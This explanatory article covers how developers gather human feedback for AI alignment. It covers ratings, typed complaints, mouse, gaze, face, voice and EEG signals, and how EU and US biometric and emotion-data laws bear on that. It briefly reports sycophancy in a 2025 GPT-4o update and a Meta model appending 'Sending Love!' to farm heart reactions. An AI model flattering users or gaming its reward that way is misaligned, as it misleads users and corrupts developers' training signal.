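# Biometric and emotion-data law and the collection of human feedback for AI alignment

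## How AI systems learn from human reactions, and why the law takes an interest

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to make answers more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, a goal that researchers call alignment. Most of the judgements are ratings, choices and written comments, but researchers have also begun to infer them from people's gaze, voice, facial expressions and brain activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. Biometric and emotion-data laws restrict who may measure a person's body or infer a person's feelings, and on what terms. A company that uses a webcam to learn which answer someone prefers may be subject to several of these laws, although none of them is mainly about AI feedback.

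### From one choice to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and then to imitate example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that imitation has limits, because good examples are expensive to write and qualities such as politeness or tone have no single correct version to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so developers show a person two answers, ask which is better, and record the choices as preference data.

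Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public collection of such records. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions can change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. The record contains the question, both answers and the choice, but not the reason for it. The user may have chosen the second answer because the name was correct, because it was more cautious, or simply because it was longer.

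One choice teaches a model very little. Developers therefore collect many and train a second model on them, the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. They usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a score. The standard formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

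$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the choices people made. The predictions depend only on the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every answer doesn't change them. A high score therefore indicates that people would probably pick an answer over its rivals, but it doesn't measure how satisfied anyone was. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong.

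In the last stage, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model stands in for people because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers still need some human feedback but want to ask for it less often to save money. They also add a penalty that keeps the main model close to its starting point, because training too hard on an imperfect score leads the model to exploit flaws in the scoring and stop improving. Some developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which tunes the main model directly on the same preference data.

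The method reproduces whatever people reward, including things they might not endorse on reflection. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a well-known case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Among other changes, the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users as an additional reward signal. The model became noticeably more flattering, and it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Feedback taken from users' facial expressions could well carry the same bias if users smile at compliments.

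Developers also have to keep collecting feedback. Models differ in how they write, and Lambert reports that judgements work best when they concern answers from the model in training or a closely related one. Meta, for example, collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. A developer who wants to learn from gaze or voice would have to record people with a sensor again in each round, so any legal problem with the sensor would recur each time.

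### Who gives the feedback, and how deliberately

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a person gives deliberately, such as a score from one to five, a thumbs-up, a written complaint, or a choice between two answers. Developers often collect finer gradations than they use. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of an online course that early work on Claude used an eight-point scale, running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Almost everyone reduces such scales to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

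Implicit feedback is a person's unstated reaction that someone else records and interprets. Copying an answer into a document, looking at it for a long time, sighing and frowning can all count. Developers want implicit feedback because explicit feedback from the public is scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that only 1–3% of users ever click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Search engines solved a similar problem long ago by learning from clicks on results, but a chatbot's answer often contains nothing to click.

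Implicit feedback is harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two difficulties. First, the data contain no definite negatives, because a user who does not copy an answer may have disliked it or may just not have needed a copy. Second, the data suffer from selection bias, meaning that the reactions a developer captures are not a fair sample of all reactions.

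Explicit and implicit feedback can each be collected with or without data about a person's body. A log entry showing that a user copied an answer is implicit feedback and contains no face or voice data. A rater who says "the second one is better" into a microphone gives explicit feedback and also creates a voice recording.

Several parties matter for the legal checks. The developer builds and trains the model. Raters are people paid to judge its outputs, whether as employees, contractors or workers on an online platform. Often a data vendor recruits the raters and sells their feedback to the developer, so a rater may never deal with the developer directly. Lambert describes a small vendor contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks after the buyer and vendor have agreed on detailed instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its September 2026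 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it partners with "data work platforms", whose workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

Users are the fourth party. They use the product for their own purposes, and nobody pays them for their reactions. Developers collect different kinds of data from them, and some of this is now public because EU rules require developers of general-purpose models to describe their training data on a form set out in the AI Office's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists text, images, audio and video from people's use of products such as ChatGPT, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists text as the only kind of data from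 users. A chat may be used for training if the user sends feedback on it, for instance with the thumbs buttons, or otherwise allows it.

Raters and users face different problems with consent. A vendor can give raters a consent form before work starts, but they may need the money too much to refuse. Users can usually decline without losing income, but they may not notice what a microphone or camera picks up, which can include other people in the room.

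### Recording, template, inference

A webcam or microphone can yield three kinds of data, and the legal checks depend on distinguishing them. A recording is the video or sound file. A template or measurement is a set of numbers software extracts from the recording or the live signal. An inference is a conclusion about the person that someone draws from the numbers, such as "this person is pleased".

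A study by Chang and colleagues shows how the three arise. Paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used the study's website to talk with language models in front of their own webcams. These workers were raters, but the study is mainly about what developers could learn from users. A new worker first picked a topic to learn about, then consented to the data collection and answered some demographic questions. Next, to calibrate the eye tracking, a program called WebGazer displayed the camera image with a green box for the worker to keep their head inside, and fitted a statistical model that estimates from the image where on the screen the worker is looking. The worker then asked the models at least three questions about the topic, over at least 90 seconds, and read the replies. In about half the tasks, the worker saw two replies side by side and marked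 the better one.

The website stored the coordinates of the worker's gaze and mouse, and the text character at that spot, roughly every tenth of a second, or about 900 times in ninety seconds. The researchers used these trajectories to calculate features such as how long the worker spent on each reply and how far down the worker read, and trained a classifier to predict which reply the worker preferred.

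The gaze coordinates are measurements, and the predicted preference is an inference. Both came from the live camera image, but the researchers did not record video. A developer who repeated the session and saved the video would have raw data, measurements and inferences after a few minutes' work. The video could also be used beyond its original purpose. Other software could later track the corners of the worker's mouth and the eyebrows to infer amusement, or compute a face template that would recognise the same worker elsewhere.

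| | Camera | Microphone | Electrodes on the scalp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Video file | Sound file | Trace of electrical activity |
| Template or measurement | Gaze coordinates, face landmarks, face template | Voiceprint, pitch and loudness over time | Strength of the signal at different frequencies |
| Inference | "Prefers the left answer", "is amused" | "Is irritated" | "Is paying attention" |

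The middle row combines two kinds of data that some laws separate. A voiceprint is a numerical description that can distinguish one speaker from others. Gaze data usually serve another purpose. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) describes how researchers divide raw eye movements into fixations, where the eye pauses to take in information, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. They then derive reading measures, such as the number of fixations on a word or the total time spent reading it. These measures describe how someone read a text, and it is not at all clear that a minute of them from a cheap webcam could identify the reader.

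Deleting one kind of data does not delete the others. If the developer erases the video, the coordinates remain, and if the developer erases those too, a note that the worker was pleased can stay on file. A stored recording can also be used to make templates later, even if nobody has extracted anything from it yet. The distinction between recordings and the data extracted from them matters when reading OpenAI's summary, which lists users' audio and video recordings as training material but does not describe making voiceprints or reading emotions from them.

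The workers in the webcam study also clicked on the reply they preferred. These clicks directly recorded the preferences that the classifier had to estimate, and collecting them did not require a camera.

### Why bodies and emotions have laws of their own

The usual argument for protecting biometric data more strictly than an email address is that nobody can replace a face or voice the way they can change a leaked password. This argument is strongest for templates that identify people and has less force for a stray note that a rater once looked bored. A better argument for protecting emotion data is that people show emotions without deciding to. A rater has much less control over a frown or a glance back at an earlier line than over what they type in a comment box. Equipment can also pick up these signs without the person's agreement or knowledge, since most laptops already contain a camera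 and a microphone. Chang and colleagues warn in their own paper that the research might encourage companies to track mouse or even eye movements without users' consent. These concerns apply to different kinds of data, which helps explain why some laws concentrate on identifiers and others on inferences about feelings.

The main laws are Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the EU's AI Act. The GDPR was adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 and Washington State passed one in 2017. In 2024, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to brain data. Many raters work in the Philippines, Kenya and India, which have also passed general data protection acts (in 2012, 2019 and 2023 respectively).

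A developer planning to collect feedback should first list what each signal records and what it adds to training, because a signal that adds little is not worth a legal risk. The developer should then check the AI Act, since a rater's consent does not make a banned practice legal. A plan that the Act allows still needs a lawful basis under the GDPR. The next checks are the laws of Illinois, the other US states, and finally the raters' countries, including whether moving the work there takes it out of reach of EU and US law. The developer can say which kinds of feedback are safe to collect only after completing all these checks. Following this order also raises the question, for legislators, of whether a developer who fails one check will drop the plan or use it on people whom the law protects less.

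## What each feedback signal records and how much it adds

Ratings, typed messages and mouse movements have the best evidence as training signals, and a developer can collect them without a camera, microphone or electrodes. The evidence for gaze is mixed. The evidence for faces and brain activity is thin or comes from settings very different from chatbots. The table shows how each signal gets from the recording equipment to the reward.

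| Signal | What the equipment captures | What software extracts | How it becomes a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | A click | Nothing more | The click is the label |
| Typed text | The user's next message | Signs of satisfaction or annoyance | A complaint marks the previous answer as a bad one |
| Mouse and keyboard | Pointer position, scrolling, key presses | Time spent on each answer, how far the user read | A classifier predicts which answer the user preferred |
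| Voice | Sound | Words, pitch, loudness, pace | Words work like typed text, and a classifier scores the tone |
| Face video | Images | Movements of facial muscles | A classifier infers an emotion or a preference |
| Gaze | Images of the eyes | Pauses, jumps, reading time per word | A classifier predicts which answer the user preferred |
| Brain activity | Voltage at the scalp | The response to a perceived mistake | A lower probability of a mistake gives a higher reward |
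| Heart and skin | Pulse, sweat | Level of arousal | Only with another signal that separates pleasure from annoyance |

### Ratings are rare, but large products collect plenty

The figure that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback has a weak source. Chang and colleagues took it from *DRIFT* by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), who appear to have relied on a 2024 blog post by a company called Nebuly. Measurements from real products also show that ratings are rare, although they count turns, conversations or messages instead of people. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that 372 software developers using an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that about 0.1% of chatbot messages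 at Meta receive a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. They call these reactions implicit, but users give them deliberately, so they are explicit feedback.

At Meta's rate, a chatbot that sends 100 million messages a day would still collect about 100,000 Love reactions. Han and colleagues built a training set of a million examples, a tenth of them with Love reactions, and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive one. They then tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3 model using helpfulness, safety and predicted Love together as rewards. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that gave Love the most weight received 28% more Love reactions than the baseline, and a version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more.

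Helpfulness and safety scores fell as the weight on Love rose, though only slightly for the milder version, and the model's tone became more bubbly. Although the Love signal came from deliberate clicks by real users, the model still learned to exploit it. When the researchers pushed the Love reward too hard, the model added closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract hearts.

Ratings also come from a self-selected group. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use Claude, cautions that these users may click the thumbs buttons mainly when an answer was notably helpful or bad. Collecting more clicks from the same people wouldn't correct this bias. The better argument for implicit feedback is therefore that it covers people who never rate anything, which a developer can test separately for each signal.

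### Complaints in the next message

Many users who don't click a button react in their next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model grade the sentiment of each follow-up message on a five-point scale. They had to strip out pasted error messages, which the model kept misclassifying as anger. The model graded about 7% of all turns as negative and 1% as positive, together more than 13 times the number of turns with a thumbs rating. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the model's grades matched theirs in 75% of cases, and in 85% of the negative ones.

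Complaints outnumber praise because satisfied people tend to leave. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that 1.25% of user messages contain positive feedback. Wang and colleagues used 88,920 conversations between people and ChatGPT, of which GPT-4 had labelled about 12% as showing dissatisfaction and 5% as showing satisfaction. Their method, DRIFT, turns each complaint into a preference pair. It treats the answer that drew the complaint as rejected and a new answer to the same request, written by the model in training, as preferred. It then trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation.

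DRIFT raised a small Qwen model's score from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests. A rival method that used replies people had liked as its good examples made the same model worse. DRIFT's weakness is that it assumes an answer written after a complaint will usually be better than the one that caused it, though no user ever approved the new answer.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether a model learns more when training uses the content of a user's feedback, such as a request for clarification, and not just whether it was positive or negative. Using the content helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Typed complaints are therefore a noisy signal, but they appear in far more conversations than ratings do and contain no measurement of the user's body.

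### Mouse and webcam gaze, tested on the same people

Any web page can log mouse movements, scrolling and key presses. Key presses reveal useful events, such as copying an answer, but typing rhythm can also help identify a person, so a log of exact timings is more sensitive than a log of events alone.

The webcam study by Chang and colleagues provides the most useful evidence on mouse data because it allows a direct comparison with gaze. Their dataset, IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models), has 1,336 tasks. Workers compared two replies side by side in 695 of them and saw one reply at a time in the other 641. The number of workers is less clear. In the abstract, the researchers attribute the 1,336 tasks to 59 workers. Later they attribute the same total to 83 workers, then describe removing 24 workers and 9.4% of the tasks after checking the workers' written summaries. That leaves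 59 workers but possibly fewer than 1,336 tasks. Twenty-seven workers did 80% of the tasks.

The researchers used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to predict which of two replies a worker had chosen. Its inputs included text length and the mouse and gaze features. For comparison, they trained ordinary reward models whose only inputs were the question and the replies. They then used each set of predictions to tune eight small language models with one to four billion parameters. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, scored these models' answers from one to ten before and after this preference tuning.

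| Source of the reward | Correct predictions of workers' choices | Average gain from preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' own choices | Not applicable | 0.11 |

The study's two main results come from different reward models. Accuracy rose from 55% to 64% when the classifier had both mouse and gaze data, but the gain from tuning rose from 0.12 to 0.35 only when the researchers left gaze out. Adding gaze to the mouse data improved accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points but nearly halved the tuning gain. Chang and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned from noise in the gaze data. Gaze without the mouse did no better in tuning than text, so on this evidence gaze was not worth recording with a camera.

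Reply length explains much of the mouse's advantage. The website displayed replies in boxes, and workers had to move the pointer into a box to scroll through a long reply. The pointer therefore followed the eyes closely for medium and long replies. For short replies, pointer and gaze positions were only weakly related, and the classifier relied more on gaze. The mouse reward also helped more as answers got longer. A product that displays replies differently, or that people use on a phone, might not get the same signal.

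Several features of the study make the numbers look better than a developer should expect:

- The researchers picked the 50 most useful inputs with the whole dataset, including the choices on which they later tested the classifier. This can inflate accuracy. With all the inputs, accuracy was 61%.
- Some inputs covered the entire session, including the time when workers were answering the rating questions. Part of the mouse signal may therefore come from the act of rating, which ordinary users rarely perform.
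- Human judges checked only 30 questions with one model. They did favour the tuned answers, but the reward in that check used both mouse and gaze, so nobody has confirmed the larger mouse-only gain with human judges.

The low score for the workers' own choices doesn't show that mouse tracks are better than asking people. Chang and colleagues used a tuning method that gives more weight to confident predictions, but a click includes no measure of confidence, so they had to use a different method for the clicks. The classifiers also learned from those clicks, so a developer who wants to learn from mouse movements still needs some people to say which answer they prefer.

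The mouse reward still beat text by 0.22, which is large compared with the standard error of about 0.05 on each gain. The result is worth repeating with more people and larger models, and a developer could do this without a camera.

### Gaze in the laboratory, and gaze without a camera

Webcams track eye movements poorly, so gaze data might be more useful when recorded with better equipment. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded 24 people with a desktop eye tracker that took 60 readings a second. All the participants had at least a master's degree. Each read 30 questions from OASST1, a public collection of rated chatbot conversations, with two answers per question shown one after the other, and then chose between the answers. The full set had 360 questions, and three people covered each part. Software matched every pause of the eye to the nearest word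 to produce a reading time for each word.

People spent slightly longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. The average difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation across 326 pairs of answers. If the differences follow a bell curve, guessing that the more slowly read answer was the rejected one would be right about 58% of the time, or about 60% for the 107 pairs on which all three readers agreed. Both figures are only slightly better than chance, and the measurements required expensive equipment and a quiet room. The researchers took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the original OASST1 ratings, which may have weakened the effect because it meant comparing one person's eye movements with other people's judgements.

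The laboratory and webcam results can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In the webcam study, people tended to spend more time on the reply they liked. Preferred answers in the laboratory were much longer, so a reader could spend more time on the whole answer and less on each word. A reader may also slow down because a sentence is interesting or because it is confusing. A long look can therefore mean different things, and a developer who used it as a preference label would have to work out its meaning for each page layout and kind of answer.

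Some of the same researchers have also used gaze without recording any rater. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) took two existing programs that predict how long a typical reader will look at each word, both trained on other scientists' recordings of people reading. They ran the programs on chatbot answers and fed the predicted reading times into a reward model together with the text. With Llama 3 8B as the base, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.5% on OASST1 and from 53.3% to 62.4% on HelpSteer2, another public collection.

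Each of these is the best result from several ways of adding the predictions, on test sets of about 400 pairs, and the baseline of 53.3% is barely better than guessing. The researchers didn't tune a chatbot with the improved reward model, so nobody knows whether its answers would have been better. They may not have been, since the most accurate reward model in the webcam study did not produce the best answers.

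The predicted reading times come from the text alone, so they contain no information about what a particular rater liked. They probably help by marking the words that tend to hold readers' attention. The method therefore appeals to developers who want some of the benefit of eye tracking without pointing a camera at raters, but its accuracy gains are not evidence that recording raters' eyes would help.

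### Voices and faces

A microphone captures words and tone together. Software can transcribe the words and treat them like typed feedback, which is enough for remarks such as "no, that's the wrong year". Using the tone also requires a classifier that measures pitch, loudness and pace and assigns a label such as "irritated". The label may be wrong, and even a correct label may have nothing to do with the answer, since a bad connection or a crying child can also irritate people. Before storing anyone's voice for this purpose, a developer should check whether tone predicts preferences better than the transcript does. That requires the kind of comparison Chang and colleagues ran for mouse and gaze data.

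Work that uses facial expressions as a reward for language models is hard to find. The closest recent example, *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig and colleagues, 2026), uses expressions to guide a tutoring chatbot's replies but doesn't train the model on them. The study tested the chatbot on simulated students, whose faces came from a large collection of videos of real people. Software measured action units, which are standard codes for the movements of particular facial muscles, such as those that raise the inner eyebrows. The tutor responded better to the student's expression when it received a description of these movements than when it had only text. A single image of the strongest expression also worked better than a random one. These results support the idea that a model can use a facial expression, but because simulated students can't prefer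 one reply to another, they don't show whether an expression reveals which answer someone likes.

Scientists also disagree about how much a face reveals about emotion. An influential older view, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, is that a few basic emotions have characteristic expressions shared across cultures. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues challenged this view in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of the evidence. They accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but found that expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. Similar facial movements can also express different emotions, and people often scowl when they aren't angry.

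Defenders of a closer link between expression and emotion have since produced evidence on a much larger scale. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used software to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to appear in particular situations, and about 70% of this pattern was the same across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not random, but the software had learned its categories from people's judgements of what faces seemed to show, so the study couldn't establish what the people in the videos felt.

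Neither side of this dispute claims enough to justify using an expression as a preference label. A real pattern across millions of videos can still be a poor guide to one rater's reaction to one answer. Even a correct reading of the emotion may lead to the wrong label. Someone may frown at an accurate answer about a medical symptom because the news is bad, or laugh at a wrong answer because it is absurd. Raters who are concentrating may scowl at every answer.

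A developer could avoid the dispute by dropping emotion labels and training a classifier to predict people's choices directly from their facial movements. An eyebrow movement would then only have to help predict the choice, whether or not it signals doubt. But the developer would need explicit choices from the same people, and would still have to show that the facial data adds information those choices don't provide.

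### Brain, heart and skin

When a person notices a mistake, the brain produces a characteristic electrical response called an error-related potential. It is involuntary, and electrodes on the scalp can pick it up. The technique for recording it is electroencephalography, or EEG. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this response to train a robot arm. A classifier examined two-second stretches of EEG and estimated the probability that the person had perceived an error. The reward was one minus that probability:

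$$r = 1 - p_{\text{error}}$$

The arm had to pick up a can and put it down elsewhere without hitting the objects around it. If the classifier was 80% sure of an error, the arm received a reward of 0.2. The researchers combined this reward with ordinary task signals, such as success or a collision.

The researchers compared three versions of the reward. With only the ordinary signals, the arm almost never learned the task, and its success rate in the last third of training was zero. It succeeded 39% of the time with the EEG reward added and 54% of the time with a detailed, hand-designed reward. Results varied widely between runs and between the people whose EEG the researchers used. For most of those people, the classifier was right 70–90% of the time.

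These numbers are weak evidence about human preferences, because nobody watched the arm. It was simulated, and the EEG came from an older recording of 12 people watching a different robot. The experiment does show that a robot can learn from a reward as noisy as a real EEG classifier would produce. Kim's master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025), reports the same experiment, so it doesn't count as a second result.

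Applying the method to chatbots would raise a timing problem. The classifier worked on stretches of EEG that began at a known moment, when the robot did something right or wrong. A reader may notice an error anywhere in a long answer, or only after finishing it and thinking it over. To find out which sentence caused the response, the developer would also need to track the reader's gaze, which means collecting a second sensitive signal to interpret the first. In their review of cognitive signals, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues also judge eye tracking cheaper and easier to interpret than brain recording.

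Heart rate and skin conductance are easier to measure because a wristband can record them, but they mainly indicate arousal. Delight and annoyance can both raise them, so they don't show on their own whether a person liked an answer. The laboratory gaze study also recorded and released skin conductance data, but its comparison of preferred and rejected answers was based on eye movements.

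## Checking whether EU law bans the collection outright

The EU's AI Act bans software that infers the emotions of people at work from their faces, voices, movements or brain signals. A developer therefore can't use webcams to score raters' satisfaction in the EU, even if the raters consent. Ratings, choices and typed comments remain legal under the Act. Emotion recognition on users outside work and school also remains legal under the Act, as long as the company tells them about it. The hardest case is software that uses gaze or mouse movements to predict which answer a rater prefers, because lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether a preference is an emotion.

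The ban is in Article 5(1)(f) and has applied since 2 February 2025. The original 2021 proposal for the Act did not contain it, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* points out. The main guide to the ban's meaning is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which the Commission approved in draft that February and adopted in July. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding force, but national authorities are likely to follow the guidelines.

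### What the ban covers

The ban applies when all five of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. It does so from biometric data.
4. The person is at work or in an educational institution.
5. No medical or safety reason applies.

A developer can meet the first condition without selling anything, because putting a system into service includes starting to use one's own software in the EU for its intended purpose. A lab does this when it builds a webcam classifier and runs it on its own raters. A lab that buys the classifier is also responsible for how it uses it, even if the seller's terms forbid workplace use. If the lab hires a data vendor to operate the classifier, the European Commission's view is that the lab remains responsible when the vendor runs it on the lab's behalf and under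 its control.

A lab that leaves the method to its vendor may not be a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses a system under their own authority. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that orders an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer. A lab that simply orders preference data could make the same argument, but not if it asks its vendor for emotion scores.

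"Emotions" has a broad meaning. Recital 18, in the Act's explanatory introduction, lists satisfaction and amusement as well as anger and sadness. The European Commission also applies the ban to software that measures students' interest and attention or employees' boredom. Physical states such as pain and tiredness don't count, and neither does merely observing that someone is smiling. Smile detection becomes emotion recognition when software infers from the smile that the person is happy. A developer has little use for a count of smiles except to infer that the rater liked the answer, and that inference is likely to bring the count under the ban.

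Article 3(34) defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's examples include voice, keystrokes, eye tracking, heartbeats and EEG. Unlike the GDPR's narrower definition, this definition doesn't require that the data could identify anyone. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, objects that under Recital 14 the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. On that reading, many emotion recognition systems would escape the ban, since software can detect anger in a voice without being able to identify the speaker. This seems a good reason to prefer the Commission's reading.

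Written text is not biometric data, so software may look for annoyance in what a rater types. Looking for it in the rater's typing rhythm, however, meets the third condition. By the same logic, a transcript of a spoken comment should count as text if the software uses only the words.

Mouse movements probably count as biometric data, so switching off the camera doesn't settle the legal question. This matters because they were the most promising signal in the webcam study by Chang and colleagues. The European Commission doesn't list mouse movements by name, but it includes the characteristic movements people make while performing a task. A record of the pointer's position ten times a second fits that description, while a note that the rater copied an answer looks more like an ordinary usage log.

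The ban covers raters who work from home, including those who do tasks for an online marketplace. The European Commission counts virtual as well as physical workspaces as workplaces, and it includes contractors, trainees, volunteers, self-employed people and job applicants as well as employees. It is less certain whether the ban covers someone who receives a small payment for a single study session.

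The rule for education is just as broad and includes online teaching and admissions tests. It applies when an institution is involved, so a school may not require its students to use a language-learning app that reads emotions, though a person may choose to use the same app at home. The face-reading tutoring chatbot that Feng and colleagues tested on simulated students would probably be illegal in a real classroom.

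An alignment lab would have a very weak case for using the safety exception on the grounds that better feedback makes AI systems safer. The European Commission limits "safety" to the protection of life and health, and requires that the system be strictly necessary and that no less intrusive method would work. A less intrusive method is available, since raters can say which answer they prefer. The medical exception covers certified medical devices, not general monitoring of stress or wellbeing. Data collected under either exception may not be used for another purpose, so a factory that monitors the concentration of people operating dangerous machines could not pass the results to a chatbot developer.

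None of the five conditions involves consent. Legislators were worried about the imbalance of power between employers and workers, which remains even when workers sign a consent form.

The guidelines also allow a call centre to use emotion recognition on its staff for "personal training purposes" if the results never reach the human resources department and can't affect anyone's assessment or promotion. This means training the employee, for example to stay calm with angry callers, so the allowance doesn't cover training a model, although AI developers could easily misread it that way.

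### Is a preference an emotion?

Suppose software tracks a rater's eyes and outputs "prefers the left answer", as the classifiers in the webcam study did. The software has no category for joy or irritation, so whether the ban covers it depends on what kind of mental state a preference is.

There is a good case for calling a preference an emotion. People often prefer an answer because it satisfies them more, and Recital 18 lists satisfaction as an emotion. A developer who turns the predicted preference into a reward is also scoring how much the person liked the answer, which looks a lot like scoring satisfaction. The European Commission warns companies not to evade the ban by calling emotions "attitudes", and a regulator could take the same view of "preferences".

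On the other hand, people can prefer an answer without feeling much about it. The user who chose "Cyril Ramaphosa" over "Jacob Zuma" may simply have known who the president was. The European Commission also accepts that eye tracking is not always emotion recognition. A university may track where students look during an online exam to catch cheating, as long as the software doesn't also look for signs such as anxiety. A classifier trained only on gaze and clicks is similar, because it links gaze patterns to choices and doesn't label feelings.

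A preference could also count as an intention, since the classifier in effect predicts which button the rater is about to press. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that intentions seem to fall outside the ban. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering intentions, mainly to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. According to the Forum, the Dutch data protection authority does too.

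| If "prefers the left answer" is... | Raters | Users outside work and school |
|---|---|---|
| An emotion | Banned | Allowed, but high-risk and subject to disclosure |
| An intention | Banned on the Commission's reading; high-risk on the narrower reading | Allowed, but high-risk and subject to disclosure |
| Neither | Not banned | Outside the rules on emotion recognition |

The narrower reading fits the wording better, because legislators defined a term that included intentions, used it elsewhere in the Act and chose different words for the ban. But a developer has to plan for how authorities will read the law, and even the Future of Privacy Forum accepts that the ban could cover some intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign.

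Predicting raters' preferences from gaze or mouse tracks is legally doubtful in the EU, though not clearly illegal. A developer will have a much better defence if the software learns only from raters' choices and outputs only a predicted choice. Internal documents that describe the output as "user delight" would undermine that defence.

The gaze method in *Seeing Eye to AI* avoids the problem, because it measures no rater and infers nobody's feelings.

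### Recording now and analysing later

A camera that only records video doesn't infer anything, so recording alone falls outside the ban, although the GDPR still applies. The ban may apply if the developer later runs emotion software on the file. Even a month later, the software would still be inferring what the rater felt at work, and Article 5(1)(f) doesn't say the inference must happen live. *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the Commission takes this view of the Act's separate disclosure duty, applying it both in real time and to later analysis.

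The ban covers inferring emotions, so deleting the video or never storing it doesn't help once the software has made the inference. A system that keeps only a satisfaction score can still break the ban.

The ban covers AI systems, so it doesn't apply when a human watches the recording and writes "looks pleased." A developer can also use such notes to build an emotion classifier for customers without breaking the ban, but would break it by running the finished classifier on raters.

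Models that take in video directly are harder to classify. A developer could give a reward model footage of the rater's face along with the two answers, and train it to predict which answer the rater clicks. This process produces no emotion labels, but the model may well learn to use smiles and frowns. This raises the same question as the gaze classifier, but the developer's position is weaker because people commonly treat a smile as a sign of emotion, while eye movements across a page have no such obvious meaning.

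### How far the research exclusions reach

Two exclusions take some research outside the AI Act. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

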